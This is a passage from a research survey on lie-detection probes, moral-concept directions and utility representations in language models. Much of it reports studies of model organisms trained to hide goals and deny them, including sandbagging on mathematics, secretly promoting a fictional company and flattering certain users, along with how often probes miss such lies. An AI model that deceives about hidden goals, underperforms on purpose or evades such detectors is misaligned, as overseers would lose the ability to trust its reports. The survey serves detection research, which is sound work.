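They next wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a few held-out examples, raised this by 0.032. Choosing the best deception-type probe separately for each dataset raised it by 0.108.

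The larger gain is an upper limit, because the researchers used the test labels to choose each probe, and the highest of 16 scores will be partly due to luck. Luck is not the whole explanation, since a probe chosen on half of a dataset came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Knowing the type of deception in advance helped only moderately. In scenarios invented for each of the 16 types, the matching probe beat the original one 12 times and was among the best three 8 times.

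The probes' scores also suggest fewer than 16 separate representations. The scores for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85. The 16 probes fell into four groups, one of which contained only the counterfeiting probe. This is closer to the spectrum that Ying and colleagues proposed for truth than to a separate direction for every kind of lie.

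*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares lies a model tells when instructed to with lies it tells spontaneously. Every prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a scenario and a true fact, followed by a question about that fact. Some prompts included an instruction to deceive, while others included only an incentive. Measured over the reply, the deception directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions.

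Probes transferred in both directions between spontaneous and instructed deception. Luikham measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of deceptive and honest replies classified correctly, for which guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached 0.98 on instructed deception, while the best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.89 on spontaneous deception. Part of the gap arises because spontaneous deception was harder to detect, as even a probe trained on it reached only 0.93 on new examples.

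Luikham also trained a probe on instructed replies to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart, but it transferred less well. On spontaneous replies, it correctly classified almost all the honest ones but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. Some information about whether a reply is deceptive is therefore common to both settings, but a probe for the type of deception may work in only one of them.

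Directions from either setting also affected the model's behaviour. Steering against deception with the direction from instructed deception made 97% of a small set of spontaneous fabrications honest, compared with 86% for the direction from spontaneous deception and an average of 35% for random directions. The best directions for steering came from the last token of the prompt, even though a probe for spontaneous deception performed barely above chance there, with a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

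### A few components that transfer

A probe may fail on a new kind of lie because it relied on the wrong part of the hidden state. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* by training probes on role-playing lies in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and testing them on sandbagging and on reports about insider trading.

They found the principal components of the role-playing data. The first is the direction along which the hidden states vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. They kept 100 components. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever component most improved the probe on the new kind of lie, while fitting the probe's weights only to role-playing lies.

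| Probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state, trained on role-playing | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Selected components, trained on role-playing | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 100 components, trained on the new kind of lie | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The figures are AUROCs. With about 15 components, performance was nearly as good as with training on the target, and on a third test the search selected eight. As in the earlier example of trivia and replies to a user, the role-playing lies contained a signal that transfers, but the ordinary probe gave more weight to other features.

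The search chose components using labelled examples of the new lies, and nobody would have such examples for an unknown kind of deception. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe each component from role-playing examples and rate how well that component should generalise. With the 19 top-rated components, the AUROC rose to 0.88 for insider-trading reports but only 0.66 for sandbagging. The experiments covered one small model and did not test whether it uses these components when it deceives.

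### Lies and honest denials in the same words

A probe may also succeed because lies are worded differently from honest replies. In one part of Liars' Bench, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it does. Denials make up nearly all of the lies but only a minority of the honest replies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) calculates that labelling every denial a lie, without reading any hidden states, would give an AUROC of 0.916 for Llama 3.3 70B.

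To remove this clue, they looked only at replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They tested directions that had done well on most of the benchmark, which ran from the average hidden state for honest characters to the average for deceptive ones. The three main versions had AUROCs of about 0.72 on these replies, which is above chance (0.5) but below the 0.733 or more that the best 2.5% of random directions scored.

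Random directions can separate some lies from honest denials because the questions before the replies differ, and any direction that responds to the subject may pick up that difference. This is a reason not to treat 0.5 as the only baseline.

Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction for knowledge by putting the same scripted denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could, and taking the difference between the average hidden states. This direction reached 0.793 in Llama, and 0.840 in a Mistral model where the limit for random directions was 0.755. It barely passed the limit in a Qwen model and fell short in a Gemma model, which had only 34 lies to test. The result suggests that some models' hidden states distinguish a false denial from a true one, though differences between the questions may explain part of the result.

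### From prompted lies to trained ones

Most of these lies came from prompts. A model that acquired a hidden goal in training might represent its lies differently. Cooney's experiments compare the two cases most directly. Researchers don't have dangerous models with known hidden goals to study, so they use model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait. Cooney surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

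Cooney therefore trained 13 new organisms, using seven hidden behaviours and two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Cooney gave a model a prompt describing it, and the model followed the prompt while writing out its reasoning. Another model lightly edited these transcripts, and Cooney then removed the prompt and trained the organism on them. One organism reasons that the user is female and that it should hide this, then replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

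Cooney kept only denials whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Because the organisms had also been trained on such reasoning, Cooney checked whether the belief affected other tasks. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, an organism that took the user to be female used the feminine "allée". On tasks like this, organisms based on one Qwen model assumed the intended gender 60% of the time, compared with 78% for those based on the other.

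For the comparison with prompted lies, Cooney took trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt and combined them with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. The detectors included a probe of the kind Goldowsky-Dill used and a new one that reads the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?". Another detector used only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in answer to 50 unrelated questions, not hidden states. The table gives median results.

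| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed dishonesty | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The trend towards better detection in more capable models (rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71) comes only from prompted lies. Detection of trained lies fell partly because of the cut-offs, which Cooney had set so that each detector flagged 1% of replies to ordinary requests. With an AUROC of 0.75, the probes still ranked many lies above honest replies, even though the instructed-dishonesty probe's cut-off had become almost useless.

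Cooney also prompted the original Qwen model to hide the user's gender, which produced the same behaviour without training. The probe for instructed dishonesty and the unrelated questions again did no better than guessing, so they had trouble with this kind of denial whether or not the model was trained to produce it. But the "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training weakened the signal it used.

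A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning did better than any of these, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney had selected lies that the reasoning revealed, which gave this detector an advantage. Cooney concludes that current detectors are far from reliable enough to support claims such as "this model does not believe that it has a hidden goal".

### Training on more kinds of falsehood

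Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results on seven of the same organisms. The team tried to detect when a model knowingly says something false. They accepted three kinds of evidence that a model takes a claim to be true: the conversation clearly shows that it does, the model states the claim once researchers remove an incentive to lie, or the model needed to learn the claim to do well in training.

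A falsehood is contextual if the conversation itself shows that it is false, as when an assistant misreports a search result from earlier in the chat. A falsehood is introspective if whether to label it false depends on facts about the model, such as whether it has a hidden goal. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, because the same labelled transcript can be used with every competent model.

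Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. In most families, a transcript contains an honest or dishonest reply, then a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", then a final "Yes" or "No". A "Yes" can therefore be honest in one transcript and false in another. A probe can't succeed just by detecting an earlier lie, since a model that lied and then admits it is now being honest.

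They trained four types of probe, all of which read six layers:

- The linear ensemble has one linear probe per layer and averages their outputs.
- The neural ensemble does the same with small neural networks.
- The covariance probe combines the layers and uses both the average hidden state over the final exchange and the way its numbers vary together.
- The axial probe is a small attention-based network that can relate any token or layer to the others.

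For a 27-billion-parameter model, the linear ensemble has about 31,000 parameters and the axial probe has 7.6 million. At test time, the researchers usually added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted the probe's score for the answer "No" from its score for "Yes".

The first introspective test used hinted answers. The researchers kept multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then told it in a note that the answer key gave a particular letter. If the model switched to that letter and then said it would have given the same answer without the key, they counted that statement as false. The axial probe was close to perfect on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. A probe could pass this test by detecting that the new answer is wrong, so a signal for factual truth might be enough.

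The second test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. All four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. The labels are weaker evidence about lying because another model assigned them by judging whether each answer was false, not whether the answering model believed it. The researchers also kept only the clearest cases, leaving out at least 81% of each model's answers. The remaining truthful answers came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so a probe could have separated them from the false ones partly by topic.

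In the third test, the researchers asked eight organisms about hidden goals. The lies were denials of a goal the organism had, and the honest replies were denials of goals it did not have. The researchers trained a separate probe for each organism, using only FIBS, which is built from contextual falsehoods. The table compares the axial probe with self-report, which is how strongly the organism favours "No" over "Yes" when asked whether it responded truthfully.

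| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the probe caught with at most 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects requests that would harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praises work uncritically if the user seems to be from Anthropic | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations about AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Presents itself favourably in comparisons | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
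| Assumes that the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Assumes that the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Underperforms on mathematics in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Promotes a fictional company to business customers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |

The median AUROC was 0.91 for both methods. Even so, most lies went undetected when false alarms had to be rare, and the probe caught at least half of the lies in only two model organisms.

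The mathematics organism was the hardest for every type of probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not believe it has the goal when it is only asked about it. They gave it a mathematics question first, so that it answered poorly before denying the goal, and the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They read this as evidence that the probe works once the model is aware of its behaviour. However, the poor answer also put an example of that behaviour in the conversation, which makes the denial more like the contextual falsehoods in the training set.

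The eighth organism shows how much a lie can depend on the model's persona. It recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, to users the system prompt identifies as enterprise customers, and behaves like the original model with users on the free tier. It denies having this goal to both groups. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users, where its AUROC was 0.75. A probe that responded only to the mention of Bird Labs would have flagged both sets of denials at similar rates. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona "believes" that it has no hidden goal. Questioning a model under one persona may therefore reveal little about what it would do under another.

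### A general feature or a combination of signals

The hidden-goal results are the best evidence so far that probes for falsehood can transfer to lies. They avoid the weakness of Ying's joint probe, which the researchers tested only on the kinds of data it was trained on. The FIBS probes learned something from visible contradictions that also applied to denials that look the same whether they are true or false.

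That does not mean the same feature is active whenever the model is telling a lie. The question "Did you respond truthfully?" gives every case the same format and prompts the model to assess its own reply. The probe may be detecting the result of that assessment, which would explain why self-report did about as well. In a lie-detection contest that Al Zami and colleagues describe, the winning method among those with access to hidden states also used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

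Self-report did much better than the probes on the two gender organisms, but the probes did better on political falsehoods in the Qwen models, where self-report's AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.96. The accuracy of self-report also depends heavily on the model. Cooney found that Llama 3.3 70B falsely reported having hidden behaviours on 17.5 to 20% of questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

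On hidden goals, the axial probe and the linear ensemble had median AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90. The gap should have been much larger if the probes needed great flexibility to combine many unrelated signals. The linear ensemble did worse on hinted answers, so flexibility helped there. But even a linear probe can combine signals, as the earlier example with weights (1, 1) showed, and training on 28 families gives it many to combine.

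The comparison with Cooney's probe also suggests that combining information matters. On questions about hidden goals, the "did you lie?" probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 and the axial probe 0.94. Linear probes trained on FIBS but each limited to one of the four deeper layers scored 0.74 to 0.86. The text the axial probe processed still included the model's reasoning, which revealed the hidden goal and so helped the probe.

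In tests on software agents, the FIBS probes detected unauthorised actions about as well as, or better than, language models that read the agents' actions, and the probes were still improving at 153,000 training examples. A probe that needed to find only one strong feature would probably have stopped improving sooner, although more varied data can also help separate one feature from whatever accompanies it. Together with Natarajan's groups of correlated probes and Yoo and Skapars's small sets of components, this continued improvement makes a few partly shared signals more likely than a single feature for lying. Researchers could test this by erasing the directions learned from some families of FIBS and checking whether new probes trained on the other families still detect hidden goals.

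## Moral concepts inside models

Probes for lying seem to rely on several partly shared signals, and the same may be true of morality. A model might have one moral feature that responds alike to cruelty, cheating and disloyalty, or it might have several features that are either unrelated or overlapping. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites, among other early evidence, 2022 work by Schramowski and colleagues. They found that language models arrange moral judgments in a way that matches human views of right and wrong, and they summarised this arrangement with a single "moral direction".

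Recognising that a text concerns morality is different from judging the act it describes, and from acting on that judgment. Most research on moral concepts tests recognition, some tests judgment, and very little tests whether either affects what a model does.

### Two ways to label moral text

Researchers have mostly taken their labels from two schemes. One is Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that human moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns, or foundations. A common version lists six, which should fall into two groups: care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people into communities. Some psychologists argue instead that all moral judgment comes down to perceived harm, which would fit better with a model having a single moral feature. A Moral Foundations label records which concern a text raises, so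 a probe trained on such labels tests whether a model recognizes that concern.

The ETHICS dataset (Hendrycks et al., 2021) follows moral philosophy more closely. The table lists its five parts and the questions that *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) used to present each part to models.

| Part | What it emphasises | Question |
|---|---|---|
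| Deontology | Duties and rules | Should this scenario occur? |
| Utilitarianism | Consequences | Which is preferable? |
| Virtue | Character | Does this behaviour reflect this trait? |
| Justice | Fairness | Is this scenario just? |
| Commonsense | Everyday intuition | Is this morally acceptable? |

The five questions call for different kinds of judgment. Deciding whether shouting at a waiter reflects the trait "rude" mostly requires knowing what the word means. The utilitarian part pairs a pleasant event with an unpleasant one, so answering correctly doesn't require judging right and wrong.

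### Six foundations, six overlapping directions

Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe for each of the six foundations on small base models from the OLMo family. Each probe learned to separate sentences about its foundation from matched neutral sentences, using 32 pairs written by another language model. The probes classified new sentences almost perfectly, but each test used only 16 sentences, and a perfect score on 16 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%. Comparing the probes' directions is more informative.

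The cosine similarities between the six directions would be close to 1 if the model had a single moral feature, and near 0 if the features were unrelated. At a middle layer of the model with about 1 billion parameters, every pair had a positive similarity, and the average was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. If every pair of six unit-length directions has cosine similarity c, the single axis that fits them best accounts for (1 + 5c)/6 of their total squared length. This is 0.38 when c is 0.26, compared with 0.17 for unrelated directions. The foundations therefore have a common component, but most of each direction is not shared.

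The overlap comes from training. Across saved copies of the model, the average cosine rose from 0.06 at the start of training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. The 7-billion-parameter model showed a similar overlap, but all the models came from one family and learned from similar text.

It is harder to establish what the foundations share. As a comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was only 0.013, so probes built this way don't always overlap. However, care and fairness are plainly more closely related than tense and topic. A stricter test would use six related non-moral subjects, such as six sports, because their probes might overlap too.

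Another possible explanation is that the common part of the moral directions is a general response to emotional text. Sentences about betrayal and cruelty are more emotionally charged than their neutral partners, and Reblitz-Richardson did not test emotional sentences without moral content. Sentiment was one of the six comparison concepts, but measuring how much emotional concepts have in common would require more than one.

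The choice of neutral sentences can also create overlap. Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with one shared pool of neutral sentences, instead of giving each concept its own matched neutral sentences. The average cosine was 0.53, twice the figure for the moral foundations, and the overlap came entirely from the experimental design.

### Do the foundations group as the theory predicts?

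Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of the theory's two groups, but the test could hardly have found any. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even if the theory's split had fitted best, the p-value would have been 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The theory's split ranked no higher than fourth at any layer of the smaller model.

A clustering method placed care and sanctity together in 10 of the 16 layers, and Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. The similarity scores give this explanation little support, because care and sanctity were less alike than the average pair at the first, middle and last layers, the three for which the paper lists scores. The method may have grouped them because neither fitted well elsewhere.

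The closest pairs in the last layer were loyalty with authority (0.42) and liberty with authority (0.39). Liberty and authority often conflict as moral concerns, but a story about a tyrant involves both. Their closeness makes sense if the probes detect a text's topic rather than the side it takes.

A further test used the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenarios that psychologists independently wrote and validated. Reblitz-Richardson computed each foundation's direction from five vignettes and compared it with the same foundation's direction from the original sentences. The cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Directions for different foundations within either dataset, computed the same way, had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 or more. A direction thus depended more on the dataset than on the foundation. Directions from only five examples are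 noisy, which lowers their similarity to anything else, but these results only weakly support the existence of stable features called "authority" or "care".

### Dilemmas and changes of style

Moral concerns often conflict, so Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, with 20 scenarios for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. Each probe learned to separate dilemmas of one type from neutral sentences. If the model represented a conflict between care and authority by combining the two, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane containing the care and authority directions. When the dilemma's direction is scaled to length 1, the squared length of its projection onto that plane is the share that the plane accounts for.

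At the best layer for each type of dilemma, the plane of the two foundations involved accounted for an average share of 0.118 of the dilemma's direction. Planes for foundations that the dilemma did not involve accounted for 0.044, and a random direction would score about 0.001. Averaging over all layers, which avoids picking the most favourable one, gave 0.091 for the foundations involved and 0.039 for the others. A dilemma's direction is therefore partly a combination of its two foundations, which contribute about equally in nearly every case.

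Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". The experiment can't rule out a pre-resolved judgment, because the training labels only separated dilemmas from neutral text. A direction fitted to those labels wouldn't show which side the model favoured, even if it favoured one. The large remainder of each dilemma's direction may not represent tension either. The dilemmas were short narratives and the original sentences were plain statements, and the paper attributes much of the difference between the two sets of directions to style.

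Under the same change of style, the probes' rankings held up better than their cut-offs. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the foundation probes to the narratives, the probes scored the moral text above its neutral partner in more than 95% of pairs. With their original cut-offs, however, they classified texts correctly only 61% of the time in the smaller model and 54% in the larger one. Suppose that moral and neutral statements score around 2 and −2, while narratives score around 5 and 3. The moral narratives still rank higher, but a cut-off of zero labels every narrative as moral. Anyone using such a probe on a new kind of text would need some labelled examples to reset the cut-off.

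### Larger models and moral questionnaires

Yu and colleagues studied seven base models and the seven assistants built from them, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used five moral foundations, leaving out liberty, with about 200 scenarios for each. They compared these scenarios with breaches of social convention that are odd or impolite but not immoral. This is a stricter test than a comparison with neutral text, because a direction that separates cruelty from bad manners has to reflect more than whether someone broke a norm.

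To see whether these directions worked on ordinary writing, the researchers took Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and projected them onto the directions. In all seven base models, posts about each foundation scored higher than non-moral posts at the layer that separated them best, so the directions formed before post-training. Even at that layer the separation was small, with a median AUROC across base models ranging from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. At some other layers, the non-moral posts scored higher. This happened at 33% of layers in the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, but only 4% in the assistant version.

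Yu and colleagues did not find the theory's two groups either. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, as they were in OLMo. Sanctity stood apart in 12 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory groups fairness with care. They suggest that training may draw fairness, loyalty and authority together because it rewards compliance. They warn against treating the pattern as a test of the theory in humans.

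They also broke down the directions with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a very large set. In one Llama model, the care direction split into features for physical suffering and emotional distress, among others. Authority features responded to government regulation and to descriptions of hierarchical roles. A base model's sanctity features included one for Christian education for children. Most of these are subjects a text might discuss, which again suggests that the foundation directions depend heavily on recognition.

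To test for causal effects, the researchers steered models along a foundation's direction while the models filled in a moral questionnaire. For each question, they averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the average rating for that foundation rose and fell in near proportion to the amount of steering. In four models, the researchers also steered with the ten sparse features closest to each direction, and this usually had at least as strong an effect.

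These results are the best evidence that moral directions affect a model's judgments. They do not show how specific the effect is, because the count covers only the foundation that the researchers were trying to change. Steering also shifted the models' answers about political ideology and personal values in ways that psychologists would expect, so a direction called "authority" might act through something broader, such as conservatism. A questionnaire also does not test behavior, so a model that rates loyalty as more important may not act more loyally.

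### Probes trained on moral verdicts

Xu and colleagues came closer to testing judgment by training probes on the correct answers to ETHICS questions in six models. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy ranged from 84% for utilitarianism to 95% for virtue when probes were tested on the part of the dataset they were trained on. The probes transferred unevenly to other parts, and still gave confident predictions when they failed. A deontology probe was 67% accurate on virtue questions, while a commonsense probe was 51% accurate on justice questions, which is no better than guessing.

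The researchers argue that a single good–bad feature would have produced uniform transfer, so models must represent the parts of ETHICS differently. But the five parts pose different questions, so transfer could be uneven even if models had such a feature. For example, one part asks whether a behaviour reflects a trait. The right answer for a cruel act and the trait "cruel" is yes, so a probe for these answers would not need a good–bad feature. When Ying and colleagues used plain ethical statements, probes trained on facts transferred to them well.

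Xu and colleagues themselves later found two more problems with the probes. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with their original predictions, so the probes had partly learned the dataset's wording. When they steered models along the probes' directions, the models became more inclined to choose answer A or answer B, but their ethical accuracy did not improve.

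This second result suggests that the probes may have been detecting which answer the model was about to give. Every prompt ended by asking for answer A or B, and the probes used the hidden state at the final token, where a model is about to produce that letter. In the utilitarian part, the researchers had randomly placed the better event first or second, so the correct label was just a letter, and a probe could have succeeded by detecting the model's upcoming choice. The same may have happened with some truth probes.

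The study also asked whether conflict between moral theories makes a model inconsistent. If the deontology and utilitarianism probes give probabilities p_d and p_u, the conflict score is

|p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

where each confidence c is 2 × |p − 0.5|. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, and the score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Models gave more varied answers when the score was higher, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.36 in three models. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that hard questions could cause both the disagreement and the varied answers. Another difficulty is that no question belongs to both parts of the dataset, so at least one of the two probes was always working on unfamiliar material. Some of the apparent moral conflict may just be failed transfer.

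In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), Shi varied the style of moral questions independently of the correct verdict. Some questions referred to rules and others to consequences, and in each style the correct verdict was sometimes to permit the act and sometimes to forbid it. One direction tracked the style and another tracked the verdict, and each had a correlation below 0.04 with the other property. So a model can represent how someone frames a moral question separately from the answer.

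Steering along the style direction still changed the verdicts. Where the two framings pointed to opposite verdicts, steering corrected errors on rule-framed questions and left the consequence-framed ones unchanged. Shi describes this as sensitivity to "moral reasoning style", a weaker claim than saying the model reasons from rules or consequences.

### Steering towards a moral theory

A stronger test of such a direction is to compare it with one for a rival theory. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) makes this comparison for Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism. A Kantian asks whether an act follows the right rule, while an act utilitarian asks how much it adds to everyone's welfare. Xu and Sun recorded hidden states in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, first under a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons, then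 under an instruction that defined one of the theories. They used the average difference between the two sets of hidden states as the steering vector for that theory.

Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how well it applied each theory. Instructing a model to apply one theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, by a combined 0.75 to 1 point. The steering vectors instead moved both scores in the same direction. On average, using a theory's own vector rather than its rival's changed its score by less than 1/12 of a point, the minimum Xu and Sun had set in advance for a useful difference. At the higher of two steering strengths, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced identical answers in 5% to 33% of cases.

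The algebra shows why. Any two vectors can be written as

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

where s is what they share and d is what separates them. If both have length 1 and their cosine is c, the separating part accounts for (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length. In these models it was only 5 to 8%, which means that the two vectors had a cosine between 0.84 and 0.90. Steering with either one therefore mostly adds s.

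The instruction "apply Kantian ethics" differs from a neutral instruction by asking for an ethical theory and specifying which one. Xu and Sun found that the part shared by the vectors for different ethical theories pointed in much the same direction as the vector for an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical theory. It also had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the part shared by instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective. Much of the "Kantian" vector may therefore represent a request to reason from some stated perspective, and little of it may be specific to Kant.

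A vector is named after the prompt that produced it, but that prompt may have changed several things at once. A researcher who tested only the Kantian vector could see more Kantian reasoning and conclude that the effect was specific to Kantian ethics, when the utilitarian vector would have done the same. Comparing the Kantian vector with random vectors would not reveal this mistake. The utilitarian vector is a better control because it also comes from a prompt that asks for an ethical theory. The same check would help with the questionnaire results. If steering towards loyalty raised ratings for authority just as much, the name "loyalty" would be too specific.

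The problem affects some steering vectors more than others. Xu and Sun used the same method for optimistic and pessimistic tones, whose vectors share less, and each vector moved answers towards its own tone. Steering along d alone also separated the moral theories to some extent. At its natural strength, d had about a tenth of the effect of an instruction. Stronger steering had between a quarter and four-tenths of that effect before the quality of the answers fell too far. A direction that contrasts two framings, as Shi's does, avoids much of the shared part, so the finding does not refute Shi's result.

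The models may still be able to tell the theories apart, since they followed the written instructions. The relevant information seems to be spread over many tokens. Xu and Sun copied the last token's hidden states, at every layer, from a prompt with the instruction into a run without it. The next-token prediction then matched that of the instructed run, but the full answer showed at most a tenth of the instruction's effect. To write a Kantian answer, a model apparently has to keep using the hidden states of the instruction's tokens, which no single steering vector replaces.

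The study's main experiment used only one layer and eight test situations, though a further 24 situations gave the same result for the main vectors. The two language models that scored the answers agreed only weakly about how Kantian an answer was. The scores covered the reasons in an answer and did not measure whether steering changed the verdict.

### Moving a probe to another model

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tested whether a moral probe fitted to one model works on another. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reason through moral scenarios in four written steps. A third model scored each step by dividing 100 points among five moral theories according to how much the step drew on each. They then trained probes to predict these scores from the hidden state at the end of the step, which is a test of recognition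 applied to the model's own reasoning.

The table gives the error in these predictions as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted mixture matches the real one. The last column gives the error from always predicting the average mixture for that step, without using the hidden states.

| Model | Its own probe | The other model's probe | Average mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.123 | 0.182 | 0.159 |
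| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.137 | 0.182 | 0.165 |

Moving a probe to a different model raised the error by 48% for Llama and 32.5% for Qwen. In both cases, the transferred probe did worse than the average mixture, even at its best layer. A moral probe therefore has to be refitted before it is of much use on another model.

This result doesn't show that the representations themselves are specific to each model, although Huang and colleagues take it as evidence that they are. One model's probe can be applied to the other because both have hidden states of 8,192 numbers, but nothing in training makes the hundredth number represent the same thing in both. Shuffling the numbers in Llama's hidden states, with matching changes to its parameters, would leave its behaviour unchanged but break every probe already trained on them. A fairer test would be to learn a mapping between the two models' hidden states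 from text unrelated to morality, then use it to transfer the probe.

The effects of steering were also inconsistent. Without steering, both models were slightly more accurate when they kept to one moral theory throughout their reasoning than when they switched between theories. Steering widened that gap from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen but removed it in Llama, where it went from 1.3 to −0.2. The steered models ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, which may account for some of the change.

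Angles and distances within each model can be compared across models even when their numbers don't match, because reshuffling the numbers leaves the angles and distances unchanged. This comparison suggests that the models share at least some moral structure, since loyalty and authority were close together in OLMo and in all 14 models that Yu and colleagues examined. But two models could treat the same moral subjects as related and still reach different verdicts, or act differently on the same verdict.

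## Preferences inside models

A model can represent an act as wrong and still choose it, so a moral probe may reveal little about what the model prefers. To study preferences, researchers instead offer a model many pairs of options, record which one it picks from each pair, and look in its hidden states for something that predicts its choices.

### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to compare 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt described two outcomes and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders to estimate how often a model would choose one outcome over the other.

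They then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. In the version they used, called a Thurstonian model, the utility of an outcome x varies from one choice to the next around an average μ_x with a spread (standard deviation) of σ_x. The model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

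where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the probability is Φ(1/√2), or about 76%. Halving both spreads raises it to 92%. Only the gaps matter, since adding 10 to every average changes no probability. A utility of 3 in one model therefore can't be compared directly with a utility of 3 in another.

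A single ranking can describe a model's choices only if the model rarely chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Random choices would form such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices between new pairs more accurately in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

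Mazeika and colleagues looked for utilities inside the models by running each outcome through a model on its own and training linear probes to predict the average and spread of the outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities. The researchers concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

Coherence is weaker evidence of a general representation of value than it may seem. Ranking options by any single number, even sentence length, never produces circular preferences. A probe could also predict many of the choices from an outcome's topic, because asteroid impacts are bad and gifts of money are good in almost any text.

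### How much depends on the question

Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, reworded them and relabelled the options, and found that the utilities of two OpenAI models stayed similar. But the order of the options sometimes mattered. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first, although it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. The researchers interpret the constant "A" as indifference, and averaging over both orders turns it into a 50% preference. The interpretation is plausible, and averaging improved the fit, but the result also shows that a forced choice can produce an answer when the model has no preference.

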